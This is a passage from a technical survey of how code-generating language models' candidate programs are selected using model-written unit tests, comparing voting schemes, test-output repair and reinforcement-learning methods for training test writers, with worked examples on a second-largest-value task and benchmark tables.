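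Models that wrote more accurate tests also wrote fewer toxic ones and gained more from CodeT. The researchers then gave weaker generators the tests that code-davinci-002 had written. CodeGen-Mono-16B rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on HumanEval, and InCoder-6B rose from 34.4% to 50.3% on MBPP, although neither model wrote better programs.

A few tests brought much of the benefit. For code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, Pass@1 was 56.5% with ten tests per task, 65.5% with up to 150, and 65.8% with up to 500. The expected outputs mattered too. When the researchers ignored them, grouped the candidates by their outputs on the same inputs, and picked the largest group, Pass@1 was 55.1%. In later comparisons, however, random inputs mostly matched or beat generated tests.

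### Why voting works, and when it stops

Suppose one correct and one wrong program compete, and each test passes exactly one of them. If a test favours the correct program with probability 0.7, and the tests err independently, the correct program wins a majority of five tests with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

With 25 tests the probability is 0.98. Many unreliable tests can therefore do the work of one reliable test.

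Real tests often pass both programs or fail both. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, handle this by defining a test's discriminative power δ as the share of correct programs that pass it minus the share of wrong programs that pass it. A test with positive δ helps the vote, one with δ = 0 has no effect on average, and one with negative δ misleads it. Let m be the number of tests, δ̄ their average discriminative power, and W the number of wrong candidates. If δ̄ is positive, choosing the program that passes the most tests succeeds with probability at least

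1 − W × exp(−m × δ̄² / 2)

With 100 wrong candidates, 500 tests and δ̄ = 0.2, this guarantees 99.5%. With δ̄ = 0.1 it guarantees nothing.

The bound assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent, given whether the program is correct. Sun and colleagues leave correlated tests to future work. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) also assumes independent tests when it analyses a vote over pass counts.

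The second-largest-value task shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose a model writes 50 tests, and the largest value appears twice in ten of them. The correct program and the second-last-item program agree on the other forty. If the model gets the expected value wrong in three of the ten, the correct program wins by 47 passes to 43. If the model overlooks the word "distinct", all ten tests expect the wrong value, as in the test that expects 5 on [5,5,3]. The wrong program then passes all 50 tests and the correct one passes 40. With 500 tests written the same way, the wrong program wins by 500 to 400.

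If a model misreads 30% of tasks and all its tests for a task share the misreading, voting with those tests picks the correct program 70% of the time, however many tests there are. CodeT also counts how many programs pass the same tests, but this offers little protection because the model that misread the task also wrote the programs.

Chen and colleagues found that with code-cushman-001, a weaker model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks had a correct candidate outside the top group. They read all 53 and attributed about a fifth to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. One ambiguous task was to sort an array in an order that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up the whole array and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs added only the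 first and last values and passed 158. CodeT chose a wrong program because the larger group had the higher product of programs and tests passed, 552 against 474.

Sun and colleagues tried to find the misleading tests without knowing which programs are correct. Their method, ACES, holds out one test, ranks the programs by their results on the others, and checks whether the programs that pass the held-out test rank higher than those that fail it. It gives less weight to tests that contradict the ranking. The table compares ACES with an equal vote and CodeT on about 200 programs and 500 tests per task, all written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

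| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| CodeT | 78.1% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| Equal vote | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| ACES, optimised weights | 84.2% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

The equal vote beat CodeT on two benchmarks and lost on MBPP, where misleading tests were more common. Among the tests that distinguished between candidates, 26% were misleading on MBPP and 19% on HumanEval.

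ACES helped most on the 89 MBPP tasks where helpful and misleading tests were mixed, solving 52 of them compared with 35 for the equal vote. On the 14 tasks with the worst tests, no method solved more than one. ACES judges each test by its agreement with the rest, so it gets little useful information when most of them mislead.

### A hundred tests per task

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how program selection improves as the number of tests grows. For each HumanEval+ task, one model wrote 200 programs and another wrote 100 unit tests. Each unit test is a set of input-output pairs, and a program passes only if it gets every pair right. The system submits the program that passes the most unit tests. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller random sets of programs and tests to estimate accuracy at each size.

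Accuracy rose with the number of tests for every pairing of program writer and test writer. With GPT-4o writing the tests, the gain was about 11 points for Llama3-8B's programs and 5 points for Llama3-70B's. Gemma-2-27B was a much worse test writer than Llama3.1-70B when each wrote one test, but about as good when each wrote 100. Ma and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's tests were more varied. Adding tests helped more on harder tasks, though this comparison left out tasks with no correct candidate program.

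Generating a hundred tests with a large model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write them. They started with programming tasks that came with solutions and had Llama3.1-70B write tests for them. They ran each test on the known solution, and when a test failed, they showed Llama3.1-70B the error so it could repair the test. A weaker model then wrote wrong programs, and the researchers discarded tests that failed to reject them. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on the remaining tests.

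The following results are for programs written by Llama3-8B, with 100 candidates per task. CodeT had the same budget of model calls and used tests generated by Llama3.1-70B.

| Benchmark | Random candidate | CodeT | Vote, tests by Llama3.1-70B | Vote, tests by CodeRM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 53.6% | 65.3% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| MBPP+ | 49.2% | 59.2% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.0% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 15.2% |

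CodeRM-8B matched or beat a test-writing model with nearly nine times as many parameters. The gains were smaller for a stronger generator, GPT-4o mini, which rose from 83.0% to 86.4% on HumanEval+.

Ma and colleagues also measured how often the tests judged programs wrongly, using programs by Llama3.1-8B on HumanEval+.

| Test writer | Wrong programs accepted, 1 test | Wrong programs accepted, 100 tests | Correct programs rejected, 1 test | Correct programs rejected, 100 tests |
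|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 13.7% | 20.4% | 46.1% | 30.6% |
| CodeRM-8B | 11.2% | 16.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 11.1% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 26.0% |

A single unit test rejects many correct programs, partly because one wrong expected output in the test is enough to fail them. With 100 of CodeRM-8B's tests combined, correct programs are 1.26 times as likely to be accepted as with one test, but wrong programs are 1.48 times as likely. By Iyengar's condition for panels of judges, a search that submitted a random accepted program would therefore have a lower ceiling on its success rate with 100 tests than with one, at least on a task with these average rates. Ma and colleagues' search does better with 100 tests because it submits the program that passes the most tests.

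They also varied the number of tests by task. A small classifier reads the language model's internal state and predicts λ, the share of the model's programs that will be correct. The value of spending b units of computation on the task is

1 − (1 − λ)^b

and a greedy algorithm gives each unit to the task where it adds the most. Take two tasks, with λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. The first three units go to the easier task, where they add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A fourth would add only 0.06 there, so it goes to the harder task, where it adds 0.1.

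Accuracy rose by at most about half a point on MBPP+. On HumanEval+ the gain was modest even when the algorithm used the true pass rates. The formula is the sample coverage after b attempts, so it suits a budget for programs better than a budget for tests, as the researchers acknowledge.

### How often are the expected outputs wrong?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked eleven models from 2023 and 2024 to write tests and counted a test as correct if the reference solution passed it. They also varied what the models could see when writing tests. They kept only tasks on which at least one model had written a wrong program, which excluded the easiest tasks.

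| What the test writer saw | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 78.3% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Description and a correct program | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Description and a wrong program | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| A wrong program only | 57.2% | 46.1% | 37.6% |

Adding a wrong program to the description lowered scores by 21 to 29 points. The last two rows are almost identical, which suggests that the models took the expected outputs from the program and made little use of the description. Adding a correct program helped little on HumanEval and MBPP and not at all on APPS. The models were less easily misled by wrong programs they had written themselves.

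The same effect appeared on 41 tasks from real Python projects, where tests written from correct code caught 13.5% of the bugs and tests written from buggy code caught 7.1%. The researchers chose these tasks because the models could write at least some correct tests for them. On most of the roughly 1,000 tasks they tried, none of the tests was correct.

This matters for code-generation search because the candidates are the only programs available. CodeT generates tests from the description alone. Ma and colleagues' test generators also receive a candidate, so its mistakes can influence the tests.

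Newer models still make these errors. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests from descriptions of harder Python tasks. Between 35% and 70% of the tests were valid, meaning that the reference solution passed them. For GPT-5 mini, the share was 61% on one benchmark and 70% on the other.

They also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. In 28, the test expected behaviour the description never asked for, and 19 misused a programming library. Another 15 misunderstood the task's logic, 12 got an edge case wrong, and 12 came from unclear descriptions. The remaining 14 broke the input rules or used the wrong output format. Many of these causes begin with how the model reads the task, so one misreading can easily affect several tests.

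Error rates are much lower when the tests only have to record what existing code does. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), wrong expected outputs accounted for 623 failures, or about 4% of generated tests. The experiment treated the existing code as correct, but the candidates in a search may be wrong.

### Repairing the outputs without a reference solution

In Taherkhani and colleagues' own system, ConVerTest, the model first writes test stubs, each with an input and a function call but no expected output. It then completes each stub several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. Separately, the model drafts programs, writes questions to check each draft, answers them and revises the program.

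ConVerTest then runs all the programs on all the tests and groups the programs as CodeT does. A group's score is the number of tests it passes multiplied by the square root of the number of programs in it, so group size counts for less than in CodeT. The system takes a program from the top group as a stand-in for the reference solution and discards every test that program fails.

The table gives the share of valid tests at each stage.

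| Benchmark and model | Tests written in one step | Most common completion | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 35% | 51% | 90% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5 mini | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 73% | 88% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 38% | 53% | 84% |
| LBPP, GPT-5 mini | 70% | 77% | 84% |

The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. On LBPP, a set of 161 hand-written Python problems, most of the gain in validity came from the filter. Even when the three models wrote tests and programs in one step, filtering gave validity rates of 89%, 76% and 80%. More careful generation mainly produced tests that ran more of the code, raising line coverage from 65% to 91% for GPT-5 mini.

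These numbers describe the tests, and the experiments did not measure whether the chosen program was correct. The filter deletes every test that the chosen program fails, so the remaining tests cannot reveal its faults. For example, if the program wrongly returns the second-last item, the filter keeps the test that expects 5 on [5,5,3] and deletes the one that expects 3.

*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) predicts the output for a given input in two ways. In the first, the model writes a program and the system runs it. In the second, the model writes pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm, and works through it step by step on the input. The system repeats each method several times and takes a vote over all the outputs, giving extra weight to a method whose outputs all agree.

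Running the program and simulating the pseudocode fail for different reasons. A program can contain a small coding error that the pseudocode avoids, and a model simulating the pseudocode can lose track during a long calculation. On problems where GPT-4 Turbo's program was correct, running it always gave the right output, and simulating the pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time. Where the program was wrong, running it gave the right output 39.4% of the time, and simulating the pseudocode did so 53.9% of the time.

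On 442 output-prediction problems from LiveCodeBench, voting among outputs that GPT-4 Turbo predicted directly gave the right answer 74.2% of the time. Voting among the outputs of generated programs raised this to 75.5%, and DuET reached 81.1%.

Han and colleagues then used the predicted outputs to choose among 20 programs written by Llama-3.1-8B. They did this on 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems, with five test inputs per problem.

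| Source of the expected outputs | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No tests, random candidate | 33.9% |
| Direct prediction, as in CodeT | 54.2% |
| Running generated programs | 48.6% |
| Simulating pseudocode | 55.9% |
| DuET | 57.4% |

Predicting test outputs by running generated programs led to worse selection than having the model predict them directly, even though running programs had given the same model more accurate outputs on a separate set of 76 problems (46.3% against 34.0%). Han and colleagues suggest that the programs used to predict outputs make the same mistakes as the candidates. When most candidates are wrong in the same way, the predicted output is wrong too, and the filter keeps the wrong programs. Selection therefore depends on both how many errors the tests contain and whether the candidates share them.

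The same model writes the pseudocode, so the pseudocode doesn't help when the model has misunderstood the description. The advantage was also smaller on a harder benchmark with a stronger generator. On BigCodeBench-Hard, with programs written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, a random candidate was correct 24.0% of the time. Selecting with DuET raised this to 25.3%, and selecting with CodeT lowered it to 22.6%.

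## Can a model be trained to write better tests?

DuET repairs expected outputs after a model has written the test inputs. Researchers can also train the model that writes the tests, which requires defining a good test precisely enough to score one.

A test is useful against a faulty program only if its expected output is correct, so that correct programs pass, and its input makes the faulty program fail. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) measures these two properties using a faulty program and a reference solution. Output accuracy is the share of tests whose expected output matches what the reference solution returns. Attack rate is the share of test inputs on which the faulty program and the reference solution return different outputs.

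### Why the two goals conflict

Inputs that break programs tend to be edge cases, so the test writer has to work out the correct output for a case that the program's author got wrong. In the second-largest-value task, [3,1,2] has an obvious answer but exposes few bugs. The input [5,5,3] exposes the program that returns the second-last item of the sorted list, but the test writer is also more likely to get its expected output wrong.

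Prasad and colleagues measured the conflict on 170 tasks from MBPP+, each paired with a faulty model-written program that passed between 50% and 95% of the benchmark's tests. The test writers worked first from the description alone, then with the faulty program in view and an instruction to break it. The arrows run from the first condition to the second.

| Test writer | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Useful tests |
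|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 21.8% → 40.6% | 39.8% → 26.9% | 9.0% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% → 39.8% | 57.3% → 40.8% | 13.5% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.3% → 52.0% | 47.3% → 48.4% | 11.4% → 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% → 54.5% | 57.3% → 60.4% | 17.3% → 33.3% |

The two small models broke more programs but also got more answers wrong, so the number of useful tests they wrote barely rose. The two larger models doubled their attack rate and lost no accuracy.

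The small models' loss may have a second cause. Huang and colleagues found that models take expected outputs from a wrong program in the prompt, and only one of the two conditions included such a program. A cleaner comparison uses only that condition and compares the inputs that exposed the bug with those that did not. Dividing the share of useful tests by the attack rate gives the output accuracy on bug-exposing inputs.

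| Test writer, shown the faulty program | Output accuracy, bug-exposing inputs | Output accuracy, other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 30% | 41% |
| Llama3.1 8B | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 54% |

The conflict appears in the three small models but not in the three large ones. A large model that finds the bug has probably also worked out the correct output. Even so, only a third of the large models' tests were useful.

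UTGen, a training method from Prasad and colleagues, starts with tasks that come with solutions. A model introduces errors into each solution and proposes test inputs, and the system keeps the inputs on which the original and faulty programs give different outputs. The original solution supplies the expected output, and a model adds an explanation of how to reach it. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the share of useful tests from 14.7% to 20.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 29.4% to 34.7% for the 32B model. On HumanEval+, a single program from Qwen2.5 7B was correct 81.6% of the time. Choosing among ten programs raised this to 85.7% with tests from an untrained generator, and to 88.0% with UTGen's tests.

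The trained models still had trouble predicting the correct outputs for their tests. In a debugging experiment on MBPP+, the system predicted each expected output eight times and kept the most common answer. Without this vote, the share of programs it repaired fell from 37.5% to 26.2% with UTGen's tests, but only from 34.8% to 30.8% with tests written from the description alone. So although UTGen was better at finding bugs, its tests led to fewer repairs than the description-only tests when the vote was removed.

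### Scoring tests with a reward

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes tests, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Early rewards were crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues, 2023) rewarded tests for having valid syntax, containing an assertion (a line that checks a result) and calling the method under test. These properties mattered then, since 31% of the untrained model's tests had no assertion and 37% never called the method. They can be checked without running the test, but they don't show whether the expected output is correct, so the test that expects 5 on [5,5,3] would get the full reward.

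In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) based the reward on execution. One part is for tests whose expected output matches the reference solution's, another is for correct tests that the faulty program fails, and a third is for the format of the answer. They also tried other mixtures while training on a fixed set of faulty programs.

| Reward | Output accuracy | Inputs that expose the bug | Useful tests |
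|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, plus any bug-exposing input | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Useful tests only | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All three parts | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

Rewarding any input that exposed a bug made the model bolder, but it got the answer right for fewer than half of those inputs. Rewarding only useful tests made it cautious. All three reward mixtures ended at about 30% useful tests, so changing the reward only shifted the balance between exposing bugs and getting answers right.

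ATGen therefore changes the faulty programs during training. Once the test writer has exposed a program's fault, another model, GPT-4o mini, writes new solutions from the task description. The system looks for one that passes the latest generated test but fails the human-written suite, and that program becomes the next target. Asking GPT-4o mini to plant a bug would have needed less computation, but the researchers worried that the test writer would learn to recognise artificial faults.

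They tested the result on 911 pairs of a problem and a faulty program, drawn from APPS and Codeforces.

| Test writer | Output accuracy | Useful tests | Useful tests, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| UTGen 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| ATGen 7B, fixed faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| ATGen 7B, adversarial | 74.4% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

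Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The adversarial loop added three percentage points, or about 27 of the 911 pairs. On the hardest third, ATGen beat GPT-4 Turbo by only one point, but this comparison puts ATGen at a disadvantage because that third contains the programs the untrained Qwen2.5 7B was worst at breaking.

The trade-off returned when the system could make up to 30 attempts to find a harder program instead of 10. The share of bug-exposing inputs rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, but output accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

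ATGen's tests also helped select programs. With ten tests per problem on APPS, they gave a Pass@1 of 35.0%, compared with 30.7% for UTGen's tests and 38.3% for human-written ones. Using more than ten didn't help. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that the reward trains the model to find one strong test, so further tests for the same program add little.

### Training the program writer and the test writer together

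Reference solutions take a lot of work to collect. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, which trains a single model to write both programs and tests without reference solutions. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE runs every program on these tests and on the trusted tests that come with the task, and records the results in a matrix with one row per program and one column per test. It treats a program as correct if it passes all of the trusted tests, and rewards each program according to how many of them it passes.

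The reward for a test is harder to define. At selection time, the system will submit the program that passes the most generated tests, so the goal is for correct programs to pass more of them than wrong programs do. Wang and colleagues call the probability of this reward precision:

P( correct program passes more tests than wrong program )

Reward precision belongs to a whole set of tests, and training needs a score for each one. To get there, consider a single test, one correct program and one wrong program. Let p_u be the probability that the test's expected output is right, p₀₁ the probability that the wrong program passes a right test, and p₀₀ the probability that it passes a wrong test. The correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. The test therefore favours the correct program with probability p_u(1 − p₀₁) and the wrong program with probability (1 − p_u)p₀₀.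 Otherwise the two tie. The correct program's average lead per test is

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

Under these assumptions, μ equals δ̄, the average discriminative power in Sun and colleagues' analysis of voting. As in that analysis, if the tests are independent, adding more of them moves reward precision towards 1 when μ is positive and towards 0 when μ is negative.

CURE estimates μ for each test from its column of the matrix. If every correct program passes the test, the estimate of p_u is 1, and μ is the share of wrong programs that fail. If any correct program fails the test, the estimate of p_u is 0, and μ is minus the share of wrong programs that pass. The reward is μ times the number of wrong programs.

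Suppose that of the 16 programs for the second-largest-value task, four are correct, four return the second-last item, and eight crash on every input.

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5,5,3], expects 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 | +12 |
| [3,1,2], expects 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | +8 |
| [5,5,3], expects 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| [5,5,3], expects 5 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 12 | −4 |

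A simpler reward, which gives 1 to any test that all correct programs pass, would score the top two rows equally and encourage easy tests. When Wang and colleagues tried it, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% with CURE's reward.

The next table shows Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before and after training. Best-of-16 selects among 16 programs with 16 generated tests.

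| Benchmark | Tests with the right output | One program | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.4% → 47.5% | 51.7% → 60.2% |
| MBPP | 72.8% → 91.6% | 76.3% → 78.5% | 83.2% → 88.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% → 81.4% | 33.5% → 40.5% | 45.1% → 50.5% |
| CodeContests | 43.8% → 86.0% | 25.6% → 32.1% | 33.4% → 44.4% |
| Codeforces | 20.7% → 82.3% | 7.3% → 12.1% | 12.5% → 25.9% |

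The last column improves partly because the programs improved. Another experiment isolates the effect of the tests by using a 4-billion-parameter CURE model to test programs written by other models. Compared with having those models test their own programs, this raised best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 5.5 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 points for the stronger GPT-4.1 mini.

### Do wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs?

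Wang and colleagues justify voting by claiming that wrong tests seldom help wrong programs. On LiveBench, they measured p₀₀, the rate at which wrong tests do help wrong programs, at 14.7% with the simple reward and 9.1% with CURE's. At 9.1%, with p₀₁ at 36.5%, μ stays positive as long as more than an eighth of the tests are right, so the claim holds on average. The claim also explains why best-of-16 raised the untrained model from 36.4% to 51.7% on LiveBench even though nearly three-quarters of its tests were wrong.

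The average hides tasks on which the claim fails. Wang and colleagues list three situations: very inaccurate tests, ambiguous descriptions, and tasks with only two possible outputs. The last can be worked out exactly. On a yes-or-no task, a wrong test expects the opposite answer, so every program that gets the input wrong passes it. If right and wrong tests use similar inputs, p₀₀ equals 1 − p₀₁, and the formula becomes

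μ = (1 − p₀₁)(2p_u − 1)

Voting then works only if more than half of the tests are right. Fewer than half of the untrained 14B model's tests were right on four of the five benchmarks. After training, more than 70% were right on all five.

Shared misreadings are a more serious exception. The 9.1% figure is an average over wrong programs whose mistakes are unrelated to the test's. When a model overlooks the word "distinct" in both its programs and its tests, p₀₀ is close to 1 for the programs that share the mistake. CURE's guarantee excludes such cases by assuming independent tests.

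### Rewarding rare branches

*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo et al., 2026) trained a much smaller test writer, with 0.6 billion parameters. The model reads a task description and a program and writes a small group of assertions, which count as one test. During training, the program is always a known-correct solution. The initial reward was −2 if the test crashed and −1.5 if an expected output was wrong. A passing test earned its branch coverage, the share of the program's branches it executed. A separate term added or subtracted 1 for syntax.

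These terms come from a bound on the reliability of voting. Let p be the probability that the expected output is right and c the branch coverage. A correct program passes with probability p. The bound assumes that a wrong program fails whenever the test reaches the faulty branch with the right expected output, so it passes with probability 1 − pc. The gap between these probabilities is p(1 + c) − 1, which grows with p and c.

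With this reward, the model tested ordinary cases and neglected boundary conditions. Suppose that a safe test covers 90% of the branches and earns 0.9. Adding the rare branch would earn 1.0 if the model gets the expected output right and −1.5 if it does not, so the attempt pays only if the model is more than 96% sure of the answer. Shi and colleagues replaced c with

(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

where α controls how steeply the reward rises near full coverage. With α = 3, covering half the branches earns 0.18, covering 90% earns 0.73, and full coverage still earns 1. The attempt on the rare branch now pays at 89% confidence.

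Shi and colleagues adjust the reward for a program's difficulty using two static-analysis measures, which are computed without running the program. Halstead difficulty depends on how many different operators a program uses and how often it reuses its variables and constants. The maintainability index combines the program's size, its number of paths and its comments. They rescale both measures to run from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard) and take their geometric mean, D. They then multiply the reward for a passing test by 1 + D and set the penalty for a wrong expected output to 2 − D. With D = 0.8, the reward for a passing test with full coverage is 1.8 and the penalty for a wrong one is 1.2. With D = 0.2, the reward is 1.2 and the penalty is 1.8. This gives the model more reason to attempt complicated programs.

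The table shows what each part contributed on MBPP+. The pass rate is the share of tests that the correct solution passes.

| Reward | Pass rate | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 51.5% | 85.1% |
| Function and syntax | 69.5% | 89.8% |
| Function, syntax and exponential coverage | 71.4% | 96.8% |
| Function, syntax and static analysis | 80.0% | 92.1% |
| All parts | 83.7% | 97.4% |

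The exponential term mostly raised coverage, and the static-analysis terms mostly raised the pass rate. Shi and colleagues highlight gains over GPT-3.5 of 29 points in pass rate and 15 in branch coverage, but on different benchmarks. On MBPP+, where the pass rate rose 29 points, coverage rose less than one.

CVeDRL selected programs slightly better than CodeRM-8B in most comparisons, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters. When choosing among Llama3-8B's programs on LiveCodeBench, it reached 16.8% accuracy, compared with 15.2% for CodeRM-8B and 11.7% for random selection. Its latency was 2.7 times lower, and the claimed speedup of more than 20 times refers to throughput per parameter.

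### Do coverage and mutation score predict how many wrong programs a suite catches?

Coverage is easy to measure, but executing a line does not check that it is correct. The second-last-item program has no branches, so [3,1,2] executes all of it and finds nothing wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test can execute every line and check the sorted result, but still miss that the function changed its input.

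Shi and colleagues infer a tight link between test coverage and selection accuracy from MBPP+, where CVeDRL led on both. Their HumanEval+ results support this link less well. The last column gives the accuracy when each model's tests were used to select among Llama3-8B's programs; random selection scored 53.4%.

| Test writer | Pass rate | Branch coverage | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, untrained | 34.5% | 73.2% | 55.8% |
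| Qwen3 32B | 65.3% | 89.5% | 70.6% |
| CodeRM-8B | 32.8% | 97.0% | 72.1% |
| CVeDRL 0.6B | 85.9% | 97.5% | 72.1% |

Very low coverage went with poor selection, but above about 90%, differences in coverage predicted little. The pass rate was a worse guide, since CodeRM-8B's and CVeDRL's pass rates differ by 53 points but the two models select equally well. One reason is that CodeRM-8B writes about seven assertions per test and CVeDRL about two, and a single wrong assertion fails the whole test. If the assertions were independent, the pass rates would imply that about 86% of CodeRM-8B's and 94% of CVeDRL's were right. Voting over 100 tests then makes up for most of the remaining difference, but with only five tests CVeDRL was clearly ahead.

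Mutation score, the share of deliberately damaged copies of a correct program that a test suite rejects, comes closer to the goal because it counts wrong programs caught. But its value depends on whether the damage resembles a generator's real mistakes, and Prasad and colleagues' debugging results suggest that it may not. With UTGen's tests, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 82.9% of programs with bugs planted by humans and 37.5% of those with mistakes made by models. The two sets come from different benchmarks, but the planted bugs were also so blatant that those programs failed every test before repair. A suite could reject all such programs and still miss the second-last-item error.

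Training on damaged solutions also transferred poorly to real mistakes in ATGen's comparison, where 16.2% of UTGen's tests were useful, against 14.4% for an untrained model of the same size. The cause could be harder problems rather than unrealistic bugs, so the comparison does not show how well mutation score predicts detection of real mistakes.

CVeDRL computes its reward without running tests on any wrong programs, so a test that passes on the correct solution with full coverage earns the maximum for that program even if it would reject nothing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are weak at distinguishing solutions and propose adding mutated programs. CURE and ATGen measure directly whether a test rejects wrong programs by running it on ones that a model wrote while trying to solve the task.

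### What the training data must contain

A model that writes tests from the description alone can still need verified material during training. Liang and colleagues give the example of PyTester, which writes tests without seeing any code but was trained on rewards that required a reference program.

| Method | Verified solutions | Trusted tests | Source of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTGen | Required | Not required | Solutions damaged by a model |
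| ATGen | Required | Required | GPT-4o mini's failed attempts |
| CVeDRL | Required | Not required | None |
| CURE | Not required | Required | The model's own failed attempts |

Wang and colleagues also used tests from a trained CURE model as the reward for training another code-generation model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. Training the CURE model still required labelled tasks.

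Because CURE depends on trusted tests, gaps in those tests can distort its rewards. Suppose the only trusted test for the second-largest-value task is [3,1,2]. The program that sorts the list and returns the second-last item passes it, so CURE counts that program as correct. The program fails the test that expects 3 on [5,5,3], so that test's reward drops from 12 to 0. The test on [3,1,2] still earns 8, even though both this program and the correct one pass it.

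## Can programs be compared without knowing the right output?

Agreement voting compares programs without expected outputs, so it does not need the verified solutions or trusted tests required to train a model to write tests. The search runs every candidate on the same inputs, groups the candidates that return the same outputs, and favours the largest group. Like CodeT, this method assumes that wrong programs rarely return the same outputs as each other.

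### How the vote works

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, score each candidate input by input. For candidate i and input j, let v(i, j) be the number of candidates, including i itself, that return the same output as i. The candidate earns a vote on that input if no other candidate has a larger v. Its score is its total number of votes:

s(i) = Σ_j 1[ v(i, j) = max_t v(t, j) ]

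The term 1[…] is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and t runs over all candidates. The search submits the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a generator writes five programs for the second-largest-value task. Three are correct, and two sort the list and return the second-last item. On [3,1,2] all five return 2, so each gets a vote. On [5,5,3] the three correct programs return 3 and the other two return 5, so only the majority get a vote. The correct programs win by two votes to one, without anyone having to work out that the answer is 3.

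Comparing programs by their outputs, without knowing the right output, goes back to two systems from 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that generated up to a million candidate programs per contest problem and could submit ten. Discarding those that failed the example tests removed about 99%, which still left thousands. AlphaCode ran the rest on new inputs from a separate model, trained to write test inputs from problem descriptions, and grouped the programs by their outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, so if the largest group was wrong, it used up only one of the ten submissions. For a version with one billion parameters, grouping made no difference at 1,000 candidates per problem but raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4% at a million.

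*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduces MBR-Exec. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a rule that picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. The loss between two programs is 0 if they return the same output on every input and 1 otherwise, so MBR-Exec submits the program that matches the most others. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, a random query from the early code model Codex was right 48.5% of the time. Choosing among 25 queries by comparing a single result from each raised this to 63.6%.

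MBR-Exec's loss ignores partial agreement between programs. Suppose one program is correct and three are wrong, and each wrong program fails on a different one of three inputs. No two programs agree on all three inputs, so all four have the same loss. But the correct program matches the most common output on all three inputs, while each wrong program matches it on only two. When Ma and colleagues tested MBR-Exec on olympiad problems with eight candidates each, selecting programs with the strict loss scored 64.4%, and selecting them with a version that counted partial agreement scored 67.9%.

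### When most candidates share a mistake

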